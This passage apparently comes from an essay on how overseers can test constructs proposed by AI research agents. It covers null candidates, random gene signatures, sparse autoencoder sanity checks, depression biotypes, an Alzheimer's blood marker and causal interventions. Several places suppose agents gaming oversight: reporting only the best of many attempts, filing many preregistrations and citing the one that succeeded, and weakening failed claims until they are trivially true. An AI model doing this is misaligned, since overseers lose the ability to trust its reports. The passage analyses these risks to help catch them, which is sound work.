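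Wu's remedy is a second test, which requires the reduction to preserve observables that someone has chosen in advance. The program reconstructs the full state from the reduced variables, recalculates the observables and computes:

score = 1 − (sum of squared errors in the observables) / (sum of their squared deviations from the mean)

Suppose the observable is energy, which equals 1, 2 and 3 in three states. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A reduction that gives back 1.2, 2 and 2.8 has squared errors that add up to 0.08, so it scores 1 − 0.08/2 = 0.96. The zero variable has to give back the same energy for all three states. The best single value is the mean, which scores 0. Wu set the pass mark at 0.5, and the zero variable failed on all 129 systems. However, the test only checks the observables on its list, so if the list contains only energy, a reduction that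 loses everything about momentum can still pass.

To find out whether the two tests would accept anything real, Wu built systems in which some variables change slowly and others quickly, so that the correct reduction was known. Together, the tests accepted all 24 correct reductions and none of the 72 nulls, which were the constant variable, random combinations of variables, and reductions that kept the fast variables instead of the slow ones. Closure alone accepted 47 of the 72. The fast variables are an instructive null because they die away almost at once, so the prediction that they will soon be zero is very accurate but useless for describing the rest of the system.

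The score of 24 out of 24 depends on someone supplying the correct reduction. When Wu's program had to estimate it, the tests accepted 17 of 24. On the public collection, none of the program's genuine attempts passed even the closure test. When Wu let it discard only one dimension of each system, one of 129 attempts passed closure and none passed both tests. Wu's explanation is that the program can propose only flat reductions, while these systems move along curved surfaces. This may be right, but it means the public benchmark provides no evidence that the tests accept correct reductions, since a test that rejected everything would have had the same record there.

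### Random genes

For constructs in medicine, a more realistic null resembles the proposal in everything except its rationale. Cancer researchers often argue that a biological process matters in a disease because a *gene signature*, a set of genes whose activity reflects the process, predicts how long patients live. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested signatures of laughter after a meal, of social defeat in mice and of where on the body skin cells come from. All three predicted survival among 295 breast cancer patients, as did more than 90 per cent of random signatures with over 100 genes.

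Venet and colleagues then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random sets of the same size. Twenty-eight were not significantly better than random genes, and 11 were worse than the typical random set. Random sets can predict outcomes because tumours whose cells divide quickly are more dangerous, and the activity of more than half of the genes measured rises or falls with cell division, so almost any large set of genes reflects how quickly the cells are dividing. When they adjusted for an index of cell division, most of the predictive power disappeared.

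The published signatures did predict survival, so a doctor could have found them useful. But because random genes also predicted survival, a stem-cell signature's association with deaths, for example, was not good evidence that stem cells drive breast cancer. Researchers had tested whether their signatures predicted survival at all, when they should have tested whether they predicted it better than random genes did.

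Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, used the same kind of null to test proposals from Kosmos, the AI agent behind the Mechanistic Ranking Score. In one proposal, which was a construct in the full sense, Kosmos averaged the activity of five genes to measure a cell line's capacity to respond to DNA damage. Kosmos claimed that this capacity predicts how strongly p53, a protein that responds to such damage, reacts to radiation. Across four cell lines, the score's correlation with the p53 response was −0.40. Of 10,000 random five-gene scores, 75.6 per cent had a correlation at least as far from zero, so Nusrat and Nusrat concluded that the hypothesis was refuted.

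That conclusion goes too far, because four cell lines are too few for any construct to pass the test. Four items can appear in 24 orders, and 18 of these (75 per cent) give a rank correlation of 0.40 or more in either direction, almost exactly the share of random genes that did so. Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, occurs in 2 of the 24 orders (8 per cent). Nusrat and Nusrat required a result that fewer than 5 per cent of random scores could match. If random scores produce all the orders about equally often, no construct could have passed, real or not. It is fair to conclude only that Kosmos had no evidence for its claim.

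Two other proposals did better. Across 16 breast cancer cell lines, the activity of a gene called CDO1 correlated 0.70 with the strength of one group of radiation responses, and only 0.39 per cent of random genes correlated as strongly. Nusrat and Nusrat count this as a well-supported discovery. But they tested it on the same data Kosmos used, and a search through 10,000 genes would find about 39 with correlations that strong. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching for strong correlations, it should be compared with the *best* gene from an equally wide search of scrambled data.

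The last proposal was a 12-gene signature for predicting the return of prostate cancer after treatment. In about 61 per cent of pairs of patients, it picked out the one whose cancer would return sooner, and only 1.7 per cent of random signatures did at least as well. On a second measure, the size of the difference in risk, 37 per cent did. Nusrat and Nusrat called the result ambiguous and suspected that the signature was partly measuring cell division again.

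Such checks are still unusual. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, finds that when these systems check whether a hypothesis is testable, they mostly check its form, such as whether it names a measurable outcome. They seldom identify the comparison that would show whether the hypothesis is true.

### Nulls that keep the suspected artefact

The choice of null determines which mistakes an overseer can catch. For recovery reserve, the imaginary hospital score, the simplest null shuffles the scores among all the patients. This breaks the link between the scores and the wards' reading schedules, which is what made the scores predictive. The shuffled scores would not predict length of stay, so the test would seem to work, but it would not reveal that the original scores predicted length of stay only because of the schedules.

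A better null keeps each patient's reading times but takes the heart rates, temperatures and blood pressures from another patient. The resulting score uses no measurements of the patient's own body. If it still predicts how long the patient stays, the reading times must be responsible. An overseer could have run this check on the first day, before any nurse mentioned the wards, but only if they suspected that reading times might matter.

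Wu recommends listing nulls by what each one preserves and what it destroys, because twenty variants of one null are not twenty separate checks. Wu also suggests a null for agents that repair their own failed proposals, though nobody ran it in that study. Such an agent may weaken a claim until it is trivially true while keeping its main terms. For example, "Low reserve delays recovery" might become "patients with low reserve tend to recover later, unless other factors intervene". Overseers can write some of these empty repairs themselves and see whether the test passes them.

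### Features inside language models

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had not corrected for testing thousands of locations at once, which would have removed the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks need a similar test, running the whole analysis on a network with random weights. Some of the resulting false findings survive a correction for multiple tests, because the effects are large compared with chance but no larger than a random network produces.

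Wu tested the features that sparse autoencoders find inside two small language models. People usually name a feature after whatever text activates it. Wu made this precise with *enrichment*, which is how often a particular word or piece of a word comes next when the feature is active, divided by how often it comes next overall. If "Paris" is the next word 0.1 per cent of the time overall and 2 per cent of the time when a feature is active, the enrichment is 20, which is above the pass mark of 4.

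The enrichment test rejected all 16 nulls, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real features. None scored above 1.2, while the original, unscrambled features scored well over 100. Wu admits that nulls this easy to reject are a weak check on the test. The sample is also small. A test that accepts 17 per cent of such nulls would still have a one in twenty chance of accepting none of the 16.

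The more informative step was to intervene by removing each accepted feature from the model's activity and seeing what changed. If a feature helps the model predict "Paris", removing it should harm that prediction more than others. Wu could test 405 features this way. Removal supported the assigned meaning for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often and as strongly but had other meanings. Enrichment is therefore far better than nothing, but removal did not support the assigned meaning for more than half of the accepted features tested.

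Some of those features may have had the named effect without the removal test detecting it. To check, Wu removed directions that ought to affect the prediction of the chosen word. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 per cent of them. It supported 40 per cent of the accepted features in that model, so if it was equally sensitive to those, about 44 per cent (0.40 / 0.90) had the named effect. Missed effects would then explain little of the shortfall. In the larger model, removing those directions often had the opposite effect, so the check failed and the test's sensitivity is unknown.

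The answer also depends on which consequence a researcher examines. When Wu switched features on in places where they are normally inactive, 65 per cent of them had the expected effect, and 30 per cent failed both this test and the removal test. Wu planned the analysis in advance but changed much of the plan after seeing the first results. The main finding does not depend on those changes, because the first run gave 0.46 against 0.07. Another 191 features stood for words too rare to test, and counting them as failures would lower the 0.45 figure to 0.31.

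Harder nulls pass standard tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained versions, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied ordinary sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights and often got scores similar to those from trained models.

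The two studies support different conclusions. A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so good scores on it are clearly false acceptances. Korznikov and colleagues' versions were only partly empty, so some of their success may have been deserved. The remaining parts could still learn, and in one version the "random" directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. The same researchers' result on artificial data, which they built with 3,200 true features, is harder to dismiss. In the more realistic of two settings, sparse autoencoders of four designs accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of the four found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

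### From acceptance rates to a probability

An overseer who knows how often a test passes real and empty constructs can work out how much a pass should change their mind. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, set out the calculation, which is Bayes's theorem:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate for real constructs / pass rate for empty ones)

They illustrate it with programs that reconstruct what a person is seeing from brain activity. Suppose 95 per cent of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90 per cent of spurious ones, because the image generator makes everything look realistic. The ratio is 1.06, so realism is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose the test is instead to use the same reconstructions to pick the true picture out of 100. Genuine ones might succeed 90 per cent of the time and spurious ones 1 per cent, which gives a ratio of 90. The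 ratio rises because far fewer spurious reconstructions pass.

Now suppose that 1 in 100 of the constructs an agent proposes is real. An overseer applies three tests, which pass real and empty constructs at rates of 95 and 20 per cent, 80 and 5 per cent, and 70 and 2 per cent. These rates are invented. For 100,000 proposals, the results are:

| | Real constructs left | Empty constructs left | Probability that a survivor is real |
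|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| After the first test | 950 | 19,800 | 5% |
| After the second test | 760 | 990 | 43% |
| After the third test, if independent | 532 | 20 | 96% |
| After the third test, if it shares the second's weakness | 532 | 347 | 61% |

The first test passes nearly all the real constructs and rejects four fifths of the empty ones, but there are so many empty constructs that they still make up 19 out of every 20 that pass.

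The last two rows differ only in which empty constructs the third test passes. If the tests are independent, the third passes 2 per cent of the 990 empty constructs that remain, and a pass multiplies the odds by 70 / 2 = 35. If it shares the second test's weakness, it is much more likely to pass the empty constructs that the second test passed. In the last row it passes 35 per cent of them, so a pass only doubles the odds. For recovery reserve, the second and third tests might be predictions for two groups of patients from the same wards, where the same reading schedule lets an empty construct pass both.

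Measuring each test separately would not reveal this. The second test alone would accept 4,950 of the original 99,000 empty constructs. If the third accepts 35 per cent of those, or about 1,730, and only 250 of the rest, its overall null acceptance rate is still 2 per cent. To detect the problem, an overseer has to run the third test on nulls that have already passed the second.

Repeated successes lose value in the same way. Kamitani and Shirakawa show that if results correlate at 0.1 with one another, 100 of them carry as much information as about nine independent results, and 1,000 as much as about ten.

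An agent that tries many versions of a construct and reports the best one also weakens the test. If an empty construct has a 5 per cent chance of passing and the agent makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The second test in the table would then be nearly useless. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore want researchers to run null candidates through the entire procedure, including the search and the choice of what to report. For an AI agent, this could mean giving it scrambled data with the usual instructions and counting how often it reports a construct that passes.

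The rates are also uncertain. Wu's pair of tests accepted none of 72 nulls, but a true acceptance rate of 4 per cent would give that result about one time in twenty. If the true acceptance rate for positives were 88 per cent, the tests would accept 24 out of 24 about as often. With these cautious rates, a pass multiplies the odds that a construct is real by about 22, which would raise a 1 per cent chance to 18 per cent. Closure alone, which accepted 47 of the 72 nulls, multiplies the odds by only about 1.5.

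Strict testing also rejects many real constructs, 468 of the 1,000 when all three tests are used. The starting figure of 1 real construct in 100 proposals is a guess. If only 1 in 1,000 is real, the probability that a construct passing all three tests is real falls from 96 to 73 per cent with independent tests, and from 61 to 13 per cent when the third test shares the second's weakness. Agents that can propose constructs with less effort may well lower the share that are real, so tests that were strict enough last year may now be too lenient.

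## Whether the construct holds in new data

Null candidates show how often a test accepts empty constructs in the data at hand. People who use a construct also need it to work for the next patient, at another hospital, and ten years from now, and a perfect record so far does not guarantee that.

### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman demonstrated the problem with an invented word, *grue*. Something is grue if it is green before a certain date, say 1 January 2040, or blue from that date on. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. Past observations therefore fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colours for emeralds from 2040 on. Examining more emeralds before then would not help anyone choose between the statements.

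Goodman called words like "green" *projectible*, meaning that past cases support predictions about future ones. It is hard to say what makes a word projectible. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. As the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) explains in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, people who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before 2040 and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is that it is *entrenched*: people have long used it to classify things and justify predictions, possibly by historical accident. The philosopher W. V. Quine instead attributed the preference to evolution, which he thought made people notice properties, such as greenness, that helped their ancestors survive.

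Neither answer helps with a construct that a machine has just proposed. Recovery reserve, the imaginary hospital score, has no history of use, and humans did not evolve to notice it. One hypothesis is that patients with low scores recover slowly everywhere. A rival hypothesis, which works like "grue", is that they recover slowly in hospitals that take fewer readings from frail patients, and that scores predict nothing elsewhere. Both fit all the records of the first hospital. New patients on the same wards would not separate the two hypotheses, just as more emeralds examined before 2040 would not separate "green" from "grue", but data from a hospital that takes *more* readings from its frailest patients could.

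No amount of data rules out every rival of this kind, because someone can always define another that diverges later. An overseer has to decide which rivals are serious. A rival is usually serious because there is a known reason the pattern might break, such as a difference in how two hospitals collect data. A new construct can then build its own record by predicting correctly where a serious rival would have been wrong.

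### Patterns that people cannot see

Neural networks often rely on patterns that people have never used and cannot perceive. In one demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, but a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Images altered to fool one network, called *adversarial examples*, also fooled other networks with different designs and training data. This is hard to explain if, as most researchers thought, the examples worked because each network had memorised noise in its own training images.

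In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT altered images until a network mislabelled them, kept the wrong labels, and trained a second network on only those images. To a person, the training set would have looked full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats. Yet the second network labelled ordinary photographs well. In another experiment, they removed patterns invisible to people from the training images. Networks trained on the resulting images were harder to fool but less accurate. The patterns evidently carried information about what was in the pictures.

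Buckner argues that this leaves two possibilities. The patterns may be real features of the world that only an "alien" perception can detect. Some birds, for example, have four types of colour receptor and see markings in each other's plumage that are invisible to most people. Or the patterns may be artefacts, which can also be good predictors. A lens flare indicates a bright light near the edge of the shot, but there is no glowing disc in the scene. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump however many waves they add. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

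Critics disputed how much Ilyas and colleagues had shown. Eric Wallace objected that the wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so the first network's knowledge might have leaked into the second. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that the knowledge could only have passed through the invisible patterns. Commenters successfully replicated and extended the experiments, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) thanked them in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Another commenter, Gabriel Goh, described invisible patterns that blend a useful feature with a useless one. These resemble "grue", since a simpler feature would predict at least as well. Invisibility is also a matter of degree. People whom Zhou and Firestone asked to guess how a computer would label nonsense images did better than chance on most of them.

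A more basic objection is that whether something counts as an artefact may depend on the purpose. Someone timing heartbeats can use the overshoot, while someone measuring the voltage has to remove it. A pragmatist might also ask why the distinction matters if the predictions are good. Quine expected mature sciences to give up intuitive similarity in favour of whatever worked best.

The distinction matters because an artefact predicts well only while the instrument and the processing stay the same. Lens flares disappear if the photographer fits a lens hood, although the light is still there. Machine-learning researchers usually test on held-out images from the same collection, which cannot reveal this dependence. Buckner therefore calls for a theory that explains when neural networks produce artefacts. Until then, an overseer can test the construct on new data collected with different equipment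 and processed differently.

### Four kinds of depression

Doctors diagnose depression when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms, which allows several hundred combinations. Psychiatrists have long suspected that the diagnosis covers several conditions. In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) proposed four "biotypes", each with its own pattern of brain activity. The study used scans of 1,188 people, but it derived the biotypes from 220 patients at two sites, all of whom had tried at least two antidepressants without responding.

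The researchers scanned each patient at rest and calculated how closely activity in each pair of 258 brain regions rose and fell together. This gave about 33,000 "links" per patient. They kept fewer than 180, choosing those that correlated most strongly with the patients' scores on 17 symptoms. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a weighted sum of links and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlate as highly as possible. This produced two such pairs, both with correlations above 0.9. One related mainly to loss of pleasure and slowed movement, the other to anxiety and insomnia. The researchers plotted the patients by their two weighted sums of links and used a clustering program to divide them into four groups.

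Drysdale and colleagues tested the biotypes on new data. When 50 patients had a second scan a few weeks later, 90 per cent were assigned the same biotype as before. In 477 people whose data had not been used in the earlier steps, the classifiers correctly identified 86.2 per cent as depressed or healthy. The biotypes also seemed useful for choosing treatment. Among 124 patients who received magnetic stimulation of the brain, symptoms fell by more than a quarter in 33 of the 40 with biotype 1, but in only 8 of the 27 with biotype 4. The researchers advised caution because this was the first attempt of its kind.

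In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) followed the same steps with 187 Dutch patients who had depression, an anxiety disorder or both. They started with 37,675 links and kept 150. The two correlations were higher than before, at 0.99 and 0.97. They repeated the analysis ten times, each time leaving out a tenth of the patients and applying the resulting weights to the people left out. The correlations in those people averaged 0.07 and −0.07.

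The collapse is less surprising given how many numbers the procedure can adjust. Among 187 people, a weighted sum of 150 columns of random numbers will reproduce, on average, about 150/186 = 81 per cent of the variation in any one symptom. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.90. Choosing the best links first raises the figure. With 37,675 links and 17 symptoms, there are about 640,000 correlations to choose from, and about 640 of them would pass a one-in-a-thousand test by chance.

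The usual significance test ignores how the links were chosen, and it gave a p-value below 0.0001. Dinga and colleagues instead shuffled the symptom scores among the patients 1,999 times and repeated the procedure each time, including the choice of links. In 64 per cent of the shuffles, the first correlation was at least as high as in the real data.

The groups held up no better. Many clustering programs divide data into clusters even when it contains none. Three clusters fit the Dutch data best, so Dinga and colleagues simulated patients from a single smooth distribution with no groups. The simulated patients separated at least as neatly as the real ones in 45 per cent of simulations on one measure and 19 per cent on another. Leaving out one real patient could also change the weights dramatically.

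None of this refutes the original biotypes, because the Dutch study was not a direct replication. Its patients were less severely ill and rated their own symptoms, and about 30 per cent were not depressed when scanned. Dinga and colleagues did not try to repeat the treatment result. They also acknowledged that the American biotypes had similar symptom profiles in patients left out of the first analysis, which would not happen if the scans and the symptoms were unrelated.

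Yet the American tests on new data left the main claim, that there are four *kinds* of depression, largely untested. Even if patients were spread continuously across the chart and the four groups were arbitrary divisions, most patients would fall in the same group when scanned again. The groups would also respond differently to treatment if response changed gradually across the chart. The evidence suggests that a patient's position on the chart is informative, but it does not show that there are boundaries between groups. This matters because a patient who moved slightly across a boundary could see their predicted chance of responding drop from 80 to 20 per cent.

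In *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity* (2024), Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues, several of whom were on the original team, studied a larger group of patients from a single site. They acknowledged that such models tend to overfit, and used a version of the method that restrains the weights. They found three stable dimensions linking brain activity to symptoms and four subtypes that passed a permutation test, and concluded that dimensions and categories may each be useful in different contexts. The original study also found four subtypes, but the matching number does not by itself show that they are the same ones.

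A stricter test is to repeat the entire analysis on new people. In *Linked dimensions of psychopathology and connectivity in functional brain networks*, researchers set aside 336 people, found four dimensions in everyone else, then repeated the analysis on those 336. Three of the four dimensions were statistically significant the second time. The symptom weights from the two analyses correlated at 0.85 for psychosis but only 0.23 for mood. Researchers can also reduce the risk that a construct fails in new data by searching through fewer measures. In *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, they based the biotypes on a small number of brain measures chosen from theory, though they too ask readers to interpret the results with caution.

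### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire and Prima Mente reported their marker for Alzheimer's disease, which is based on the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood, in January 2026. Dying cells release these fragments. The fragments vary in length partly because DNA in a cell is wrapped around protein spools that protect some stretches from being cut. About 147 letters of DNA wrap around each spool, or 167 counting the stretch that joins it to the next.

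Prima Mente used Pleiades, its 7-billion-parameter network, to build a classifier for Alzheimer's from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire found that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected to find methylation, chemical marks on the DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease.

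To test the idea without the network, they calculated seven simple measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidates, about 31 for each of the 81 people in the training data. They resampled these people 100 times, kept the 11 candidates that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the resamples, and combined them in a standard statistical model. They also replaced each person's measurements with ranks, so that a laboratory whose fragments all came out slightly short would not shift the results.

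Choosing stable candidates is sensible, but it protects against coincidence less than it seems to, because every resample comes from the same 81 people. A strong coincidence among them will tend to reappear in most resamples. The real test was on 25 people from a separate cohort, who differed from the first group in age, in how doctors had diagnosed them and possibly in how laboratories had handled their blood. The model scored 0.78, which means it gave the patient the higher risk in 78 per cent of pairs of one patient and one healthy person. Guessing would score 0.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.95, so the marker could be almost useless or excellent.

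Goodfire also reports that fragment length held up better in the second cohort than previously reported kinds of marker. Methylation scored 0.55, and estimates of which cells the DNA came from scored 0.54. But the interval for methylation (0.29 to 0.79) overlaps heavily with the one for fragment length, so data from 25 people are not enough to tell which is better.

The researchers then tried their final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62), close to chance. They take this as a sign that the marker may be specific to Alzheimer's rather than a general effect of brain cells dying. That is a fair reading, but a classifier that had learned something about how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would probably fail on the Parkinson's samples too. The result in the second Alzheimer's cohort is better evidence against an artefact, as long as the two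 cohorts did not share a flaw.

Goodfire warns that fragment length may be predictive because it correlates with other differences between patients and healthy people (confounders). Age is an obvious candidate. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* describes a study of 1,446 people in which the sizes of blood DNA fragments changed with age. Patients and healthy people in the training group were well matched for age and sex, which should have kept the model from simply learning age. An overseer would want to confirm that the patients and healthy people among the 25 test subjects were also well matched.

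The markers do not yet seem to have been independently confirmed. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* describes them as undergoing experimental validation, with a publication to follow, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026. According to the trade publication GEN, Prima Mente is following people over time and collecting blood and brain tissue. Such studies could show whether fragment lengths change before symptoms appear and whether they reflect changes in the brain.

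Blood markers for Alzheimer's can be tested in more people than the 106 in the fragment-length study. NIH's *New Alzheimer's blood test may tell when symptoms are around the corner* (2026) describes a study of 34 circular RNAs, small loops of genetic material, in more than 1,200 people from several cohorts. The circular RNAs identified people with signs of the disease about as well as the leading blood test, and were better at predicting who would develop symptoms. The researchers obtained similar findings in two independent cohorts.

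A larger sample reduces the role of chance. The width of a confidence interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people, so testing 250 people instead of 25 would have narrowed the interval for fragment length from a width of 0.39 to about 0.12. But a larger sample would not remove a confounder. If age explained the score, testing more people would only give a more precise estimate of the effect of age.

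### Searching through many definitions

Goodfire selected its 11 measures using only the training group. If it had selected them using the 25 test people, a score of 0.78 on those people would have been very weak evidence that the measures work. If 12 of the 25 had the disease, a useless marker would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and would reach 0.78 less than one time in a hundred. But if somebody tried 100 unrelated useless markers on the same people, the best would score about 0.80 on average. A larger test group reduces this effect. With 250 people, the best of 100 would score only about 0.59 on average.

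AI systems make it easy to run such a search without noticing. Dell and Rambachan describe an economist who asks a language model to label documents. Even with a fixed rubric, the economist has to choose a model, a prompt, various settings and perhaps a persona for the model. Studies of congressional bills and financial headlines found that these choices can change the size, statistical significance and even sign of the final result. In 2025 Baumann and colleagues repeated labelling tasks from 21 published studies and found that a few rewordings of the prompt could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant.

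Economists faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when cheap computing let them run thousands of regressions and report the ones they liked. Dell and Rambachan argue that the search has now moved from the choice of analysis to the earlier choice of measure. Defining economic policy uncertainty as whatever a particular model and prompt produce would avoid this problem, but two researchers with different prompts would then be studying different things, and every finding would be in doubt whenever a company released a new model.

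They recommend having people apply the rubric carefully to a random sample of the documents, and using that sample to correct for the model's errors. Suppose one prompt finds uncertainty in 30 per cent of a million articles and another finds it in 18 per cent. Researchers label 500 random articles by hand. On these, the first prompt's figure is 8 percentage points too high and the second's is 4 points too low. Both corrected estimates are 22 per cent, apart from sampling error, so researchers gain little by searching for a prompt that gives the result they want. A less accurate model only makes the corrected estimate less precise.

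This correction assumes the rubric is fixed, so a researcher or an agent can still search through rubrics. Three other precautions limit that search.

One way to test a construct is to withhold some of the data from the agent. Someone else keeps the test data and releases only a score, after the agent has fixed the construct's definition. Dell and Rambachan point out that if the search never touched the held-out data, it doesn't matter how a hypothesis arose, so an overseer can judge an expert's hunch and a language model's suggestion by the same standard. The two mug-shot features, being well groomed and being heavy-faced, passed this test by predicting judges' detention decisions on held-out data. But held-out data become a weaker test once someone uses the scores to choose between versions. Goodfire reports scores for six versions of its classifier on the same 25 people, with the highest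 at 0.84, and anyone who chooses that version for its score needs to test it on new people.

The sealed data must also be real measurements. Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, reports the computational biologist Thomas Burger's warning about using AI-generated data as evidence. A laboratory experiment can still show that an AI system's idea is false, but if the system fills in missing measurements, its mistakes become part of the evidence. An agent that tested recovery reserve on simulated patients would mostly be testing its own assumptions.

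Preregistration means writing down the definition, the outcome, the patients and the pass mark before anyone sees the results. It would have been useful for the biotypes, because "there are four kinds" and "position on two scales predicts response" need different tests, and preregistration would have required stating which claim was being tested. But an agent can write a plan in seconds, so an overseer needs to see every plan it files. Otherwise it could file a hundred and later point to the one that succeeded.

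This is also the reason to keep a log of rejected candidates. If the log shows that an agent tried 100 definitions on the 25 test people, the overseer knows to compare a score of 0.78 with 0.80, not with 0.5. The log also lets the overseer repeat the whole search on shuffled data. Dinga and colleagues did this, but they had to ask the original researchers about several steps missing from the published paper, including how many links to keep. The computer that runs an AI agent's code can record every attempt automatically, which is more reliable than asking the agent to list them afterwards.

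Even a complete log understates how much searching led to the construct. Training a network amounts to trying a vast number of functions, which nobody can count as separate attempts. The agent may also have read published studies of the same patients and so benefited from other people's searching. The log therefore gives only a minimum number of attempts. The less certain the true number is, the more an overseer should rely on patients whose data did not exist when the agent fixed its definition.

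## Whether changing the construct has a definite effect

A construct can keep predicting correctly in new hospitals without helping a doctor who wants to change patients' outcomes. The doctor needs to know what effect changing the construct would have, and whether that effect depends on how it is changed. The philosopher James Woodward's *interventionist* account of causation addresses such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains its basic idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a means of changing E. On this view, changing a good explanatory variable has a stable effect, however someone changes it.

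### Predicting an outcome and changing it

*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) sets out Woodward's conditions for changing a variable "in the right way". An ideal intervention takes control of the variable away from its usual causes, affects the outcome only through that variable, and is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Tossing a coin to decide who gets a drug meets the third condition, but the drug violates the second if a side effect also influences the outcome.

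Paracetamol would raise a patient's recovery reserve, the imaginary hospital score, because it brings temperature back to normal sooner after surgery, but it might not get anyone home earlier. If reserve is a bodily capacity, paracetamol changes an indicator of the capacity but not the capacity itself. To test the capacity, an overseer has to find something that does change it, perhaps an exercise programme before surgery, and see whether patients then leave sooner. If reserve is only shorthand for the recovery times of three vital signs, shortening any of them does raise it, and the overseer has to find out whether each way of raising it has the same effect.

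Many good predictors don't need to pass this test. Nobody expects altering the DNA fragments in a patient's blood to slow Alzheimer's disease, but the fragments could still be excellent for diagnosis. Experiments on a model also can't replace experiments on the world, because removing a feature from a network shows what the network relies on, but not how changing the construct would affect a patient.

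### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate the problem with total cholesterol, which they treat as the sum of two components. In their simplified example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Suppose each extra unit of LDL adds 0.02 to a person's risk and each extra unit of HDL subtracts 0.01 (both figures are invented). There are many ways to raise the total by 10:

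| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | +10 | +0.20 |
| +5 | +5 | +10 | +0.05 |
| 0 | +10 | +10 | −0.10 |
| −10 | +20 | +10 | −0.40 |

If neither component falls, the change in risk can be anything from −0.10 to +0.20. If one falls while the other rises, the change can lie outside that range. Raising total cholesterol by 10 therefore has no definite effect on the risk of heart disease.

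Total cholesterol can still predict well. In Spirtes and Scheines's own figures, LDL and HDL are each either high or low, and the total is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The risk of heart disease is 0.8 if the high one is LDL and 0.1 if it is HDL. In their imaginary population, 32 per cent of people have a medium total because of LDL and 12 per cent because of HDL, so the average risk in the medium group is:

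(0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1) / 0.44 = 0.61

The average risk is 0.4 for people with a low total, 0.61 for people with a medium total and 0.3 for people with a high total. These averages would hold in every large new sample from the same population. But setting one person's total to medium produces a risk of either 0.8 or 0.1, never 0.61.

A randomised trial of a single drug would not reveal the ambiguity. If the drug produced a medium total with high HDL, the trial would measure a risk of 0.1, and doctors could not tell from the results that another drug could produce a risk of 0.8. Randomisation balances the differences between patients, but it can't show what would have happened with an untested treatment. An overseer who wants a trial of an AI system's construct should therefore ask for at least two ways of changing it.

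Spirtes and Scheines also describe a version that passes, in which a medium total gives a risk of 0.3 whichever component is high. But total cholesterol still has no definite effect on a second imaginary disease, which depends on HDL alone, so a construct passes or fails only in relation to a particular outcome. In the passing version, knowing the components doesn't help predict heart disease once the total is known. An overseer can check existing records for this pattern by comparing patients who have the same total but different LDL levels. If those with more LDL have more heart disease, changing the total may not have a definite effect, although the patients might also differ in other ways.

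The example generalizes to any construct that is a weighted sum of components. If each component has a steady effect per unit, changing the sum has a definite effect only if those effects are proportional to the weights. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, consider calories, which they calculate as 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein, with each in grams. Calories have a definite effect on body mass only if a gram of fat has 9/4 the effect of a gram of carbohydrate, and a gram of protein has the same effect as a gram of carbohydrate. They also consider gross domestic product (GDP), which combines consumer spending, investment, government spending and trade. GDP has a definite effect on average income only if an extra billion of investment has the same effect as an extra billion of government spending, which is far from obvious.

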